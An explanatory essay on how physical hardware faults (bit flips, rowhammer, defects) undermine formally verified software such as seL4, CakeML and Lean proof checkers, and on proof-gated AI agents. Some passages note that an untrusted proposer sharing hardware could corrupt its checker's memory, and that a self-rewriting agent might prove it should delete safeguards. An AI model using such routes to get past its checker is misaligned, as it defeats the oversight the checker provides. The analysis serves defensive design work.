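# Physical hardware assumptions beneath formally verified reasoning

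## What a machine-checked proof says, and where the hardware comes in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program does what its specification requires. Such proofs are usually too long and detailed for people to check reliably, so a computer checks them. What is proved is a theorem about a mathematical model of a machine, in which memory keeps whatever a program stored there and addition always gives the right sum. Real computers nearly always behave that way, but particles from space flip bits, heavy use of one part of a memory chip can disturb another part, and some processors have flaws that occasionally make them miscalculate. The hardware assumption is the premise that the physical machine's behavior matches its formal model. A verified program's guarantee depends on this assumption about the computer running it, and confidence in the proof depends on the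 same assumption about the computer that checked it.

### A small proof and its checker

In *Machine-Checked Proofs and the Rise of Formal Methods in Mathematics*, de Moura defines a formal proof as a logical argument for a statement's truth within a formal system. In practice, each step must follow one of a fixed list of rules, so a program called a proof checker can test the steps.

The presentation *Lean*, about the programming language and proof assistant of that name, has an example short enough to follow in full. A two-line program reverses a list. The reverse of the empty list is the empty list. The reverse of a list with first item x and remainder xs is the reverse of xs with x added at the end. Given [1, 2, 3], the program returns [3, 2, 1]. A theorem then states what happens to two lists joined end to end, where the sign ++ joins them:

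reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs

A tester could check the equation reverse (xs ++ ys) = reverse ys ++ reverse xs on a thousand pairs of lists, but the proof covers all pairs, by induction on xs. If xs is empty, both sides are reverse ys. Suppose the equation holds for some list xs, and put one more item x in front of it. The left side becomes reverse (xs ++ ys) ++ [x] by the program's definition. This equals reverse ys ++ reverse xs ++ [x], because we supposed the equation holds for xs. The last two pieces together are the reverse of the longer list, so the equation holds for lists of every length. Lean's checker accepts this proof and rejects an attempt to prove that the reverse of [1, 2, 3] is [1, 2, 3].

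A verified program is one with an accepted proof that it meets its specification. Only the checker has to be right, so designers keep it small, while the software that searches for proofs can be large and unreliable. The Lean manual describes Lean's checker as a minimal component that only checks proofs. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* presents a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, few enough for a patient person to read in full. That code still runs on the same kind of processor and memory as any other program.

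Suppose a stray particle flips one bit in memory while the list program runs, changing the 3 (binary 11) to a 2 (binary 10). The machine then prints [2, 2, 1]. The theorem is still true, but it describes a computation that the machine did not carry out.

### From the specification down to physics

Larger verified systems have several descriptions, each more detailed than the last. The best-known such system is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) show its scheduler, the code that decides which task runs next, at three levels of detail. The specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, or the idle task. A more detailed version requires the scheduler to search the queues from the highest priority down and take the first ready task. The C code does the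 same with pointers and arrays.

The proof that connects these levels shows refinement, which means that for every step the lower level can take, the upper level allows a matching step, and the same relation between the two levels' states holds before and after. Because each level refines the one above it, the C code refines the short specification, and a large class of properties proved of the specification also holds for the code.

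The 2009 proof went only as far as the C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, explains that this assumption is no longer needed, because a separate set of tools now proves that the compiled binary has the meaning the main proof gave to the C code. Those tools rely on a formal description of the instruction set, which defines the instructions a processor offers and what each one does to registers and memory. The proof does not guarantee that a given chip follows that description. Heiser writes that if irradiation or over-exercised memory makes the chip misbehave, the proof's guarantees no longer hold.

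| Layer | What it is | What connects it to the layer above |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement in logic of what the program must do | Human judgment that it says what people want |
| Source code | The program as programmers write it | Proof |
| Machine code | The program as the processor reads it | Proof in the most thorough projects, otherwise trust in the compiler |
| Instruction set | The meaning of each instruction | The proof about machine code takes this meaning as given |
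| Circuit description | The logic gates and registers that carry out instructions | Testing by the chip maker, and proof for a few processors |
| Transistors | The chip as the factory made it | Manufacturing tests |
| Physics | Charge, heat, wear and radiation | Measurement |

A proof about software normally covers only the source code or, in the strongest cases, the machine code, interpreted using a formal specification of the instruction set. Projects that also verify the processor's design can extend the proof to the circuit description. The last two rows concern a particular physical chip, which engineers learn about through tests and measurements.

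### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers use three words for the stages by which a physical disturbance becomes a wrong result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, calls the cause a fault, the incorrect part of the system's state an error, and the departure from correct service a failure. In the list example, the particle strike is the fault, the 2 stored in memory in place of a 3 is the error, and the printed [2, 2, 1] is the failure. The paper also counts software bugs and operators' mistakes as faults, but the faults that break a hardware assumption are physical disturbances and defects.

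Many faults never cause a failure. A program may overwrite an incorrect value before reading it, or never read it. A fault can also lie dormant for a long time. A flawed multiplier, for example, does no harm until a program multiplies numbers that expose the flaw. So bits flip more often than programs go wrong, and a machine that passes its tests may still contain a fault they never triggered.

The relevant physical faults come in three kinds. The most familiar is the transient flip, in which a particle deposits charge in a circuit and changes a stored bit without damaging the hardware. Chip engineers call the result a soft error, though Avižienis and colleagues use that term for errors from any intermittent fault. Pickard (2024), in *When zero becomes one*, recounts the case of a Belgian election in 2003 in which a candidate on electronic voting machines received 4,096 votes that nobody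 could account for. A bit flip was inferred from the number, because 4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, exactly what one bit adds to a binary count when it changes from zero to one. If the machine reports no error, as in that case, the result is silent data corruption.

Patterns of memory access can also cause faults. Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. To read a row, the memory controller activates it, which can electrically disturb the neighbouring rows. Rowhammer, which researchers first disclosed in 2014, exploits this by activating a row repeatedly to flip bits in its neighbours. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) gives tens of thousands of activations as an example, and also covers RowPress, a related effect in which holding a row open for a long time flips bits with far fewer activations. Rowhammer's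 activations must happen in quick succession because the memory periodically refreshes every row, so *JENGA* (2026) defines a row's threshold as the largest number of activations within one refresh interval that flips no bits. The problem has grown as manufacturers shrink memory cells, because smaller cells hold less charge and are easier to disturb.

Rowhammer contradicts the formal model more directly than a particle strike does. In an instruction-set description, reading one address doesn't change the contents of any other, but on a vulnerable chip, a program that only reads memory can change another program's data.

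Defects are lasting flaws in a particular chip, caused by manufacturing or wear. Some are permanent and give the same wrong answer each time. Others are intermittent and appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or data values. A defective processor core may compute correctly for months and then return the wrong result for a multiplication without warning.

Chips can also have design mistakes, known as errata. Avižienis and colleagues note that manufacturers keep finding these throughout a processor's life and list them in periodic updates. Every copy of the chip has the same mistake, so it doesn't help to replace one copy with another of the same model, or to run the program on two identical chips and compare the results. Both remedies can help against a physical fault, which usually affects one copy at a time. A proof about the circuit description can rule out a design mistake, but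 it cannot show that a given chip is free of physical defects, because a chip made from a correct design can still differ from that design.

### Measuring failures, and correcting some of them

Hardware failure rates are usually so low that engineers count them per billion hours of operation. The unit is FIT, for failures in time, and one FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. For a constant rate of λ FIT, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

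p = 1 − exp(−λt / 10⁹)

which for small values is almost exactly λt / 10⁹. A calculator from the chip maker Texas Instruments runs the formula backwards, from the fraction of units that have failed after a given time to the rate in FIT.

Pickard gives a rate below 50 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops, the small storage elements inside a processor. At 50 FIT, the chance of a failure in a given hour is 50 / 10⁹, or one in 20 million, and the average wait for a failure is about 2,300 years. But ten thousand machines with one megabyte of flip-flops each have a combined rate of 500,000 FIT, which is an average of one failure every 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

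JEDEC's *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021), an industry standard, restricts its methods to failures that occur at a constant rate. Particle strikes in a fixed location come reasonably close to that, but the rate of Rowhammer failures depends on which programs are running and may jump from zero to near certainty when an attack starts. An average rate is also of little use for defective cores, because a few machines have all of the failures and the rest have none.

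Error-correcting memory, or ECC, is the usual protection against memory errors. It stores extra check bits alongside the data. A toy version writes every bit four times, so the only valid patterns are 0000 and 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, giving 0001, the nearest valid pattern is still 0000, and the hardware corrects the mistake. If two bits flip, 0011 is equally far from both valid patterns, so the hardware detects an error but cannot recover the data. Three flips give 0111, which the hardware wrongly changes to 1111 while reporting only a routine correction. Four flips give 1111, which is a valid pattern, so the hardware detects no error.

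Real codes use far fewer extra bits. A common one adds 8 check bits to each 64 bits of data and keeps any two valid patterns at least four flips apart, so it corrects any single flip in a word and detects any two. Three or more flips may be detected, miscorrected or missed. The code therefore protects well against isolated particle strikes, but less well against a cause such as rowhammer that can flip several bits in one row. ECC in memory also doesn't protect against wrong arithmetic. If a defective core computes a wrong sum and stores it, the memory adds check bits that match the wrong sum.

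### An agent that acts only on proofs

A proof-gated agent takes a proposed action only if its checker accepts a proof that the action meets a stated criterion. A component called the proposer generates the actions and writes the proofs. It may be very capable, and nobody has to trust it. If the checker accepts a proof, an actuator such as a motor, a valve or a network connection carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent takes its fallback action, which might be to do nothing.

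*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) presents something close to this design. An operating-system kernel runs untrusted code if the code comes with a proof that it obeys the kernel's published safety policy. In the paper's example, the kernel keeps a table with two words for each user process, a tag and a data word. A process may submit code that reads its own entry, but the code may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel computes a logical formula from the submitted code, whose truth guarantees that every memory access follows the policy, and then checks the proof of that formula. For the network filters tested in the paper, this one-time check took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the code then ran at full speed.

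Their proofs concern an abstract machine that omits the real processor's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts. The hardware assumption is that the real processor behaves just as the abstract one does when it runs code with a valid proof. Suppose the kernel accepts a proof, and then a bit flips in the register that holds the address of the process's table entry. The code may then write to another process's entry, even though the proof was valid and the checker made no mistake.

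The checker can reject a valid proof or accept an invalid one. After a false rejection, the agent falls back, loses the benefit of one action, and can often submit the same proof again. After a false acceptance, the agent does something for which it has no guarantee, perhaps irreversibly. The public test suite Lean Kernel Arena ranks proof checkers accordingly, first by how many invalid proofs they accept and then by how many valid ones they reject. Some entrants in its late-2026 round accepted invalid proofs because of software bugs. A hardware fault can make even a bug-free checker accept an invalid proof, because the check is a long computation with a yes-or-no result, and one flipped bit may be enough to change that result.

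How much worse a false acceptance is than a false rejection depends on what the system does after a rejection. A program that declines to install an update can wait a day with little harm. For a controller landing an aircraft, doing nothing may be as dangerous as doing the wrong thing, so false rejections need a strict limit too.

Faults in the proposer are much less worrying. If a flipped bit garbles a proof and it no longer establishes the claim, a working checker rejects it and the agent falls back. If the flip changes the proposed action and the proof still goes through for the changed action, that action also meets the criterion, though it may be less useful than the original. Necula and Lee make the same point about deliberate tampering, which goes undetected only if the altered code is still safe. The checker already has to withstand hostile proofs, because The Lean Language Reference's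 *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and random damage is easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

The argument depends on the checker working and on the proposer being able to affect it only through the proposal. Shared hardware can undermine the second condition. If both run on one computer with vulnerable memory, the proposer's reads and writes could flip bits in the checker's data, without the proposer having to produce a convincing proof.

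## What seL4, CakeML and proof checkers assume about hardware

If a proposer and a checker share a computer, the operating-system kernel must keep each out of the other's memory. seL4 has a proof that it does this, and the seL4 project has published the assumptions behind the proof. The developers of CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and of several proof checkers have also published their assumptions. These documents show which layers of the system each proof covers and what is assumed about the layers below.

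### seL4's published assumptions

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists seven assumptions. Two of them concern parts of the kernel's own code. About 340 lines of the ARM version are handwritten assembly, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware, and the proof takes them to be correct. The proof also starts only once the kernel sits correctly in memory in a consistent initial state, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of boot code. By comparison, the verified code runs to 10,000 lines, according to the seL4 project's overview of its proofs. The developers review the unproved lines by hand.

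The hardware assumption is a single entry, which requires that nobody has tampered with the machine, that it runs within its operating conditions, and that it works as the formal model predicts. Particle strikes, rowhammer and manufacturing defects all come under it. Like Heiser, the seL4 project states that the proof's predictions do not apply if a cosmic ray changes memory, and it adds that ordinary testing doesn't help against this either. Researchers have tried running duplicate copies of software on seL4 and comparing the results, but the proof doesn't cover that safeguard.

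A separate entry covers the kernel's management of the hardware. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in a cache and recent translations from programs' addresses to physical addresses in a translation lookaside buffer. The kernel has to clear or update both at the right moments, or the processor may use stale contents. The proof models neither. It assumes that the assembly routines manage them properly and that this work has no other effect on the kernel's behavior.

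The entry on virtual memory, the mechanism that separates programs from each other and from the kernel, concerns human error. The proof assumes that memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs. The developers justify this assumption by proving a set of conditions on the kernel, but they wrote the list of conditions themselves, and the proof assistant can't check that it is complete.

Some devices, such as network cards, use direct memory access (DMA) to write to memory without going through the processor. seL4's proof assumes that such devices are absent or well behaved. An ordinary driver running outside the kernel cannot break the kernel's security, but a driver for a DMA device can direct the device to overwrite the kernel, so that driver needs its own proof. Many computers have a unit that limits which addresses a device can reach, but none of the configurations in seL4's *Verified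 Configurations* accounts for it. The network card or motor controller that carries out a proof-gated agent's actions may well be a DMA device.

Only the proof that secrets do not leak relies on the remaining assumption, that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The project knows this is false, because the model omits timing, so the theorem holds only for the channels in the model.

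How much a user has to trust also depends on the chip. *Verified Configurations* lists the proof about compiled code for only one board, which has an ARMv7 processor. *The seL4 verification project*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, lists it for both ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V. Neither source lists such a proof for 64-bit ARM or x86, so users of those processors still have to trust the C compiler.

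Besides the seven assumptions, the proof relies on two more: that the axioms of higher-order logic are consistent, and that the prover checked this particular proof correctly. The project thinks both are very likely true, and advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the seven instead. Most of the work uses the prover Isabelle/HOL, which has a small trusted core. The step from C to machine code also uses two automatic solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR, which the project considers less trustworthy than Isabelle. The computer that ran these tools matters only to the second assumption. A flipped bit in its memory could have caused Isabelle to accept a faulty proof, but anyone can guard against that by running the proof again on another machine.

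### What CakeML's theorem concludes

CakeML's main theorem relates a source program to the machine code compiled from it, as Fox, Myreen and colleagues explain in *Verified Compilation of CakeML to Multiple Machine-Code Targets*. If the compiler succeeds and a machine starts with the resulting bytes correctly installed in memory, then the machine's input and output behaviour is one the source program could produce, except that the machine may run out of memory and stop early.

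The exception exists because a CakeML program can use lists and numbers of any size, while a real machine has finite memory. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project’s Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls the exception an irritating get-out clause and describes a later method for proving that a particular program stays within a memory limit.

The machine in this theorem is a formal model of an instruction set. Fox and colleagues used five such models, for two versions of ARM and for x86-64, MIPS and RISC-V. The CakeML compiler now has six targets. People had tested the five models against real hardware or test suites, but had not finished testing the newer ARM model. seL4's verification also used the older ARM model, so an error in that model could undermine proofs in both projects.

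The theorem allows an interrupt handler or another process to change the state of the machine after each instruction, provided that the registers and memory on which the CakeML program depends stay as they were. The theorem therefore still applies after a bit flips in memory that the program does not use, but not after one flips in the program's own data.

### Silver and other verified processors

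CakeML's theorem also assumes that the surrounding system loads the program properly and carries out its requests to read input or print output. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, replaced much of this with proof. They designed a simple processor, Silver, and joined its correctness theorem to the compiler's. Their main example is a program that counts the words in its input. The argument has four parts:

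1. The source program always finishes and prints the right number of words.
2. The compiler turns the source program into a particular list of bytes. The researchers ran the compiler inside the theorem prover, so this result is itself a theorem. By the compiler's correctness theorem, the bytes also print the right number when a machine runs them in the environment that the theorem assumes.
3. A small library of Silver machine code reads input and prints output in the way that the compiler's theorem requires.
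4. The Silver circuit, written in the hardware description language Verilog, implements the Silver instruction set. After any number of instructions in the model, there is a number of clock cycles after which the circuit's registers and memory match the model's.

Together these give one theorem about the circuit. If memory starts with the right code and at most about 5 MB of input, the circuit eventually halts after printing the right answer, or only the beginning of it if the program runs out of memory.

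The work exposed a mistake in CakeML's earlier theorem. Part of its assumption about how pointers line up in memory was inconsistent, so no machine could satisfy it. The prover had still accepted the theorem, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible. The researchers found the inconsistency only when they tried to prove that Silver met the assumption.

The first attempts to run programs on Silver also failed, because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. CakeML's startup checks detected this and stopped the program, which the theorem's out-of-memory clause permitted. The revised startup code can no longer stop in this way.

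Lööw and colleagues ran the word counter, a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler itself on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Sorting a file of 1,000 lines took a few seconds. Compiling a one-line program took about four hours, compared with two or three seconds on a modern Intel processor.

A proof about the division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor could have prevented a design mistake. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that the Pentium sometimes divided incorrectly. For example, it gave 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The cause was five missing entries in a lookup table in the circuit, and nobody could have proved the circuit correct without restoring them.

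Silver's developers assumed that their formal account of Verilog agrees with the commercial tool that turned the processor's Verilog description into an FPGA configuration, and that this tool has no bugs. They also had to trust the FPGA, the memory chip, some connecting circuitry, and a Python script on a separate ARM processor that loaded the memory and handled printed output. Myreen reports that Lööw later built a verified compiler from Verilog to a netlist, which is a list of the chip's basic components and the connections between them. With this compiler, developers can rely less on the commercial tool, but they still have to trust the chip.

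The Silver theorem assumes, rather than proves, that memory returns whatever the processor stores there. A bit flip in the memory chip breaks this assumption. Many FPGAs also store their own configuration in memory cells, where a flipped bit can change the circuit, so that the processor on the board is no longer the one in the proof. People have long disputed whether a theorem of this kind can establish anything about a physical machine.

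Lööw and colleagues compare Silver with two earlier projects, CLI and Verisoft. Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues later took a different approach in *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021). They observed that bugs can arise when the developers of neighboring layers make subtly different assumptions. To remove such differences, they proved both layers against the same formal model of the interface. Their system switches a light on and off in response to network commands. Silver's programs read input loaded beforehand and then halt, whereas the light controller has to keep responding to messages as they arrive. The theorem about the controller is therefore about the sequence of exchanges between the processor and its devices.

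| Project | Processor | Software | Unproved step toward hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI, late 1980s and early 1990s | FM9001, very simple | Compilers for two small languages without input or output | Translation into the chip maker's format, then manufacture |
| Verisoft, 2000s | VAMP, which can execute instructions out of order | Partly verified compiler for a C-like language | Translation into Verilog |
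| Silver, 2019 | Silver, simple and slow | CakeML programs, including the compiler itself | Translation of Verilog into an FPGA configuration |
| Erbsen and colleagues, 2021 | RISC-V | Light controller with its device drivers | Translation of the processor design into an FPGA configuration |

The processors in the table are all far simpler than those in laptops and servers, where most verified software runs and most proof checking takes place. The correctness of the circuits in laptops and servers is still an assumption.

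### Small trusted cores and independent rechecking

Every theorem described so far depends on a proof checker, and designers have two main ways to limit how much of a checker people must trust. Paulson's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) describes one that Robin Milner devised about half a century ago. The prover treats theorems as a special type of data, which the rest of its code can create only by calling a small set of functions that implement the rules of inference. Isabelle/HOL works this way and doesn't need to store proofs afterwards.

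Lean stores a complete record of each proof, which other programs can check. Lean has its own checker, called the kernel, and there are several independent ones, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. The hope, Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, is that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be in another.

Paulson is skeptical of storing proofs for independent checking, because stored proofs take up a lot of memory and, as of July 30, 2026, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a prover's own checker had missed. That same week, a false proof was reported to have passed both Lean and the independent checker nanoda.

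### Checker and runtime bugs found in 2026

The false proof was a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, you always reach 1. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, made with AI assistance, on July 25. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces its acceptance to two unrelated bugs. Lean's checker dropped certain arguments in the definition of a data type without checking them, so an ill-formed expression there could go undetected and lead to a contradiction. nanoda did check those arguments, but its version from the week before had a different bug that let the expression through.

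De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. The notes on the fix (Lean, 2026) give the same advice. lean4lean had the same bug as Lean, because its code for data types is a port of Lean's. A checker gives less protection if its developer copied the relevant part from the program it checks.

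In the notes for its September release, Lean (2026) describes three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. nanoda caught the false proofs based on one bug but accepted the false proof based on another. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory while Lean programs run, and did not affect checkers built without that runtime. nanoda would therefore have protected against two of the three bugs, which is better than Paulson's experience suggested.

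The runtime bug involved a 32-bit counter that tracks the number of references to an object. A specially made input could make the counter exceed its maximum and wrap around, and the runtime could then reclaim memory that was still in use. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove a contradiction. The same release also requires version 6.3.0 or newer of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

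A bug found in April shows how a verified program can depend on unverified code beneath it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes giving an AI agent a verified file-compression program to attack. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the verified code, but it had found one in Lean's runtime. A request for an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes made the size calculation wrap around, so the runtime set aside about 23 bytes and then allowed far more data to be written there. The agent also crashed the program through its archive reader, which nobody had verified.

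Two other bugs were less serious for people checking untrusted proofs. Lean (2026) reports one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. It can be exploited only if the malicious program runs in the same process as the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as correct because of a bug in how it handles text. The discoverers stress that this bug was not in the checker. Both bugs are reasons to keep a proposer's code out of the checker's process, even without considering faults in memory chips.

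All of these are software bugs, which an update can fix, and they don't show how often hardware makes a checker fail. The counter bug is still relevant to hardware because it shows that corrupted memory inside a checker can lead to false acceptance. But somebody had to design that corruption carefully, and a random bit flip is much more likely to cause a crash, a false rejection or no effect.

Rechecking a proof with a different checker on the same computer protects against software bugs, but protecting against a defective core requires running the second check on different hardware, where the same checker is enough. Some program must still read the two results and decide whether to act, and a fault there can undo the benefit of both checks.

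### Verified proof checkers

A more thorough response to software bugs is to prove the checker itself correct. Early work on *Lean4Lean* (2024), an effort to verify a Lean checker in Lean, uncovered one soundness bug. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) announced con-leche, a checker whose proof is complete. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and its proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. The theorem states that any collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory is itself inconsistent. It can check Mathlib, a mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds with eight threads. Breitner recounts that people turned to con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis after it appeared in November 2026.

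The theorem about con-leche covers only its algorithm, so Lean's compiler and runtime still have to run that algorithm correctly. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate the checker into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust to mislead both checkers. Lean's strictest checking mode also runs its original checker with a memory allocator that stops the program when it detects corruption. The allocator can turn some false acceptances into false rejections, but it cannot detect a processor that adds incorrectly.

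Other projects have extended the proof of a checker down to machine code. Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, has a trusted core of about 1,700 lines of Lisp. The core checks proofs that more powerful versions of the prover are sound, and those versions then take over the checking. Davis and Magnus Myreen proved that the core accepts only true statements, and they combined this result with a proof about the x86 machine code of the Lisp runtime that executes it. Candle, which the CakeML project describes as a verified version of the prover HOL Light, has a similar theorem covering the machine code that CakeML's compiler generates. Users of these systems don't have to trust the compiler or runtime, but they still have to trust the machine model and the hardware.

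Mario Carneiro's Metamath Zero aims for the same result with a very simple logic and a checker small and fast enough to rerun easily. The system is meant to check a proof that its own checker is correct, stated in terms of the program's x86 instructions. Even if the proof holds, users still have to trust the x86 model and the processor that runs the checker. A processor fault during the self-check could make the checker accept a faulty proof, so running it on several machines is still worthwhile.

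The proof checker that Lööw and colleagues ran on Silver accepts proofs in OpenTheory, a shared format for higher-order logic. Its guarantee extends one level further, to the Verilog circuit, but like the word counter's, it does not cover the FPGA or its memory.

### What a list of assumptions can't measure

seL4's record of defects is the closest these projects come to a measurement. The project reports no functional defects in its verified code in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. In the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including code that depends on assumptions about the hardware, the compiler and booting. This is good evidence that proof works where people apply it, and that the published list of assumptions shows where to look for mistakes. But the record covers only mistakes in code, not bit flips or defective chips,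 and it gives no failure rate per hour.

A list of assumptions cannot give that rate. seL4's list is the same for a computer with error-correcting memory as for one without it, and for a computer on the ground as for one in orbit, where radiation is much stronger. A shorter list also doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk. Running the CakeML compiler on Silver removes the need to trust an operating system and a complicated commercial processor. But the job takes about 5,000 to 7,000 times as long as on an Intel processor, so at the same rate of bit flips, a flip during the job is nearly that many times as likely.

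## How formal models of proof-gated agents treat their own hardware

People who use seL4 or CakeML can read the published assumptions and decide whether a particular computer meets them. An agent that uses proofs to decide how to change itself cannot leave that judgment entirely to its users, because its proofs are partly about the computer it runs on. Theorists have modeled such agents mathematically since 2003, and their models differ in where, if anywhere, they allow for a hardware fault.

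### The Gödel machine's hardware axioms

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine's entire state, including its memory and registers, is one long string of bits. A fixed function determines the next state from the current state and the state of the environment. The initial program contains an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher, which tries many short programs that write proofs. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds one, the machine sets a "switch bit" to 1 and hands control to the new program. Until then, it keeps running its current program.

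The proofs start from axioms about the hardware, the rewards, the environment and the machine's initial contents, along with ordinary mathematics. Schmidhuber's example of a hardware axiom concerns the instruction pointer, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. For every time t before the end of the machine's life, and every number n too small to cause an overflow,

if pointer(t) = n and jump(t) = 0, then pointer(t + 1) = n + 1

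Under the axiom, the pointer goes up by one each cycle unless a particular bit signals a jump, with no other exceptions. If the pointer moves from 1000 to 1001 and a particle flips the bit worth 16, the pointer becomes 1017 and the processor skips sixteen instructions, which makes the axiom false of this machine.

One false axiom can do a lot of damage because the machine also adds observations to its proofs. The instruction state2theorem reads part of the memory and records the contents as a theorem. Schmidhuber argues that running a program is sometimes the quickest way to find its result, and that the computation itself then proves the result correct. The instruction guards against values that change while the machine reads them, but not against values that a fault has changed.

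If a fault changes a memory cell from 0 to 1, the axioms may still imply that the cell holds 0, because no instruction has written to it. Once the machine reads the cell, it can prove both that the cell holds 0 and that it holds 1. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove that any new program is worth switching to. Schmidhuber's main theorem, that each rewrite is better than waiting for a later one, assumes that the axioms are consistent, but a single flipped bit can make them inconsistent with what the machine observes.

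Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has no separate checker to catch a theorem corrupted by a hardware fault. The machine can change a proof only through a few instructions that follow the rules, so Schmidhuber considers it impossible for an incorrect theorem to get in, and the final test checks only the form of the last theorem. This resembles Milner's design for theorem provers and has the same weakness on real hardware. If a bit flips in a stored theorem, later steps will build on the altered version. Likewise, only one instruction in the model can set the switch bit or start the new program, but on a physical chip a particle could set the bit and a wrong jump could start the program.

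The axioms also determine which rewrites appear useful. Suppose the designers include a routine that stores important data twice and compares the copies. According to axioms that describe perfect memory, the routine takes time and never helps, so the machine might prove that it should delete it. Designers who want such safeguards to last therefore have to include the possibility of memory faults in the axioms.

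### Theorems that are only probably true

Schmidhuber briefly discusses unreliable hardware near the end of the paper. He grants that "any physical hardware is error-prone" and calls the extension to probabilistic hardware straightforward, because the machine already calculates with chance events in its environment and would treat its own hardware the same way. Its proof verification would also have to allow for the fact that no theorem is certain. Schmidhuber points out that this avoids some contradictions. If the axioms imply only that a cell very probably holds 0, reading a 1 there does not contradict them.

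The new hardware axioms are easy to write down. One axiom might be that, whatever the current state, the next state is correct with probability at least 1 − ε. The probability that N consecutive cycles are all correct is then at least 1 − Nε, even if the faults are not independent. With ε = 10⁻¹⁸, a program that runs for 10¹⁵ cycles, about four days on a 3 GHz processor, has at most a one in a thousand chance of an error.

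To calculate the expected reward, though, the machine would also need axioms that describe which bits flip, how many flip together, and how likely each pattern is. For rowhammer, these probabilities depend on the addresses that a program reads, so a single value of ε would not be enough for all programs.

Changing the verification of proofs is harder. Suppose the machine proves that a new program will run correctly with probability 0.999. That probability doesn't include the chance that a hardware fault occurred while the machine was deriving the theorem, and such a fault could also have produced a theorem with a probability of 0.999999. If the machine then calculates the chance of a faulty derivation, it uses the same hardware, so that calculation could be faulty too.

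Deriving the theorem twice and comparing the results would help, but the machine can't calculate how much without an axiom about how often both derivations go wrong in the same way. The designers would have to get that axiom from measurements. Schmidhuber's passage gives neither a fault rate nor a revised procedure for verifying proofs, so "straightforward" fairly describes the new axioms but not the new verifier.

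### The chance that the boundary breaks down

Most formal models of agents place the agent's computing outside the world it acts on. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), warn that an agent may tend toward very risky behavior if it does not recognize that something might alter its memory or computer. They first describe an agent that proposes its own next version, while the environment determines what that version actually is. In their final model, the environment carries out all of the agent's computation, as the physical world does for a real computer.

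One illustration uses a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent is a pattern of cells, and it scores a point for each moment that one part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from elsewhere and destroy the heart, so the agent must avoid them. A bit flip needs no special treatment in this framework, because the environment just returns a different version of the agent from the one the agent proposed.

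Orseau and Ring write that the Gödel machine, as defined, cannot predict or control effects on the physical device that runs it. Schmidhuber, however, suggests that a machine with a hundred-year life might spend ten years building faster hardware. The two views are compatible if the new hardware is a separate computer. The axioms could describe that computer as part of the environment, but they permanently specify how the machine's own chip behaves.

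Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), combine Orseau and Ring's approach with a proof-gated agent. The agent makes one observation, o. The proposer, which they call the suggester, returns an action a and a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

where EU is expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent never has to calculate EU, only to reason from its definition. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the agent does at least as well as its fallback action, as long as everything provable in its proof system is true. The conclusion also requires a working checker, and their model simply takes that for granted.

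An action can include a self-modification, which leaves the agent with a new policy π′ for choosing its next action. The expected utility of such an action is

EU(o, a) = P′(\*) · EU′\* + Σ P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

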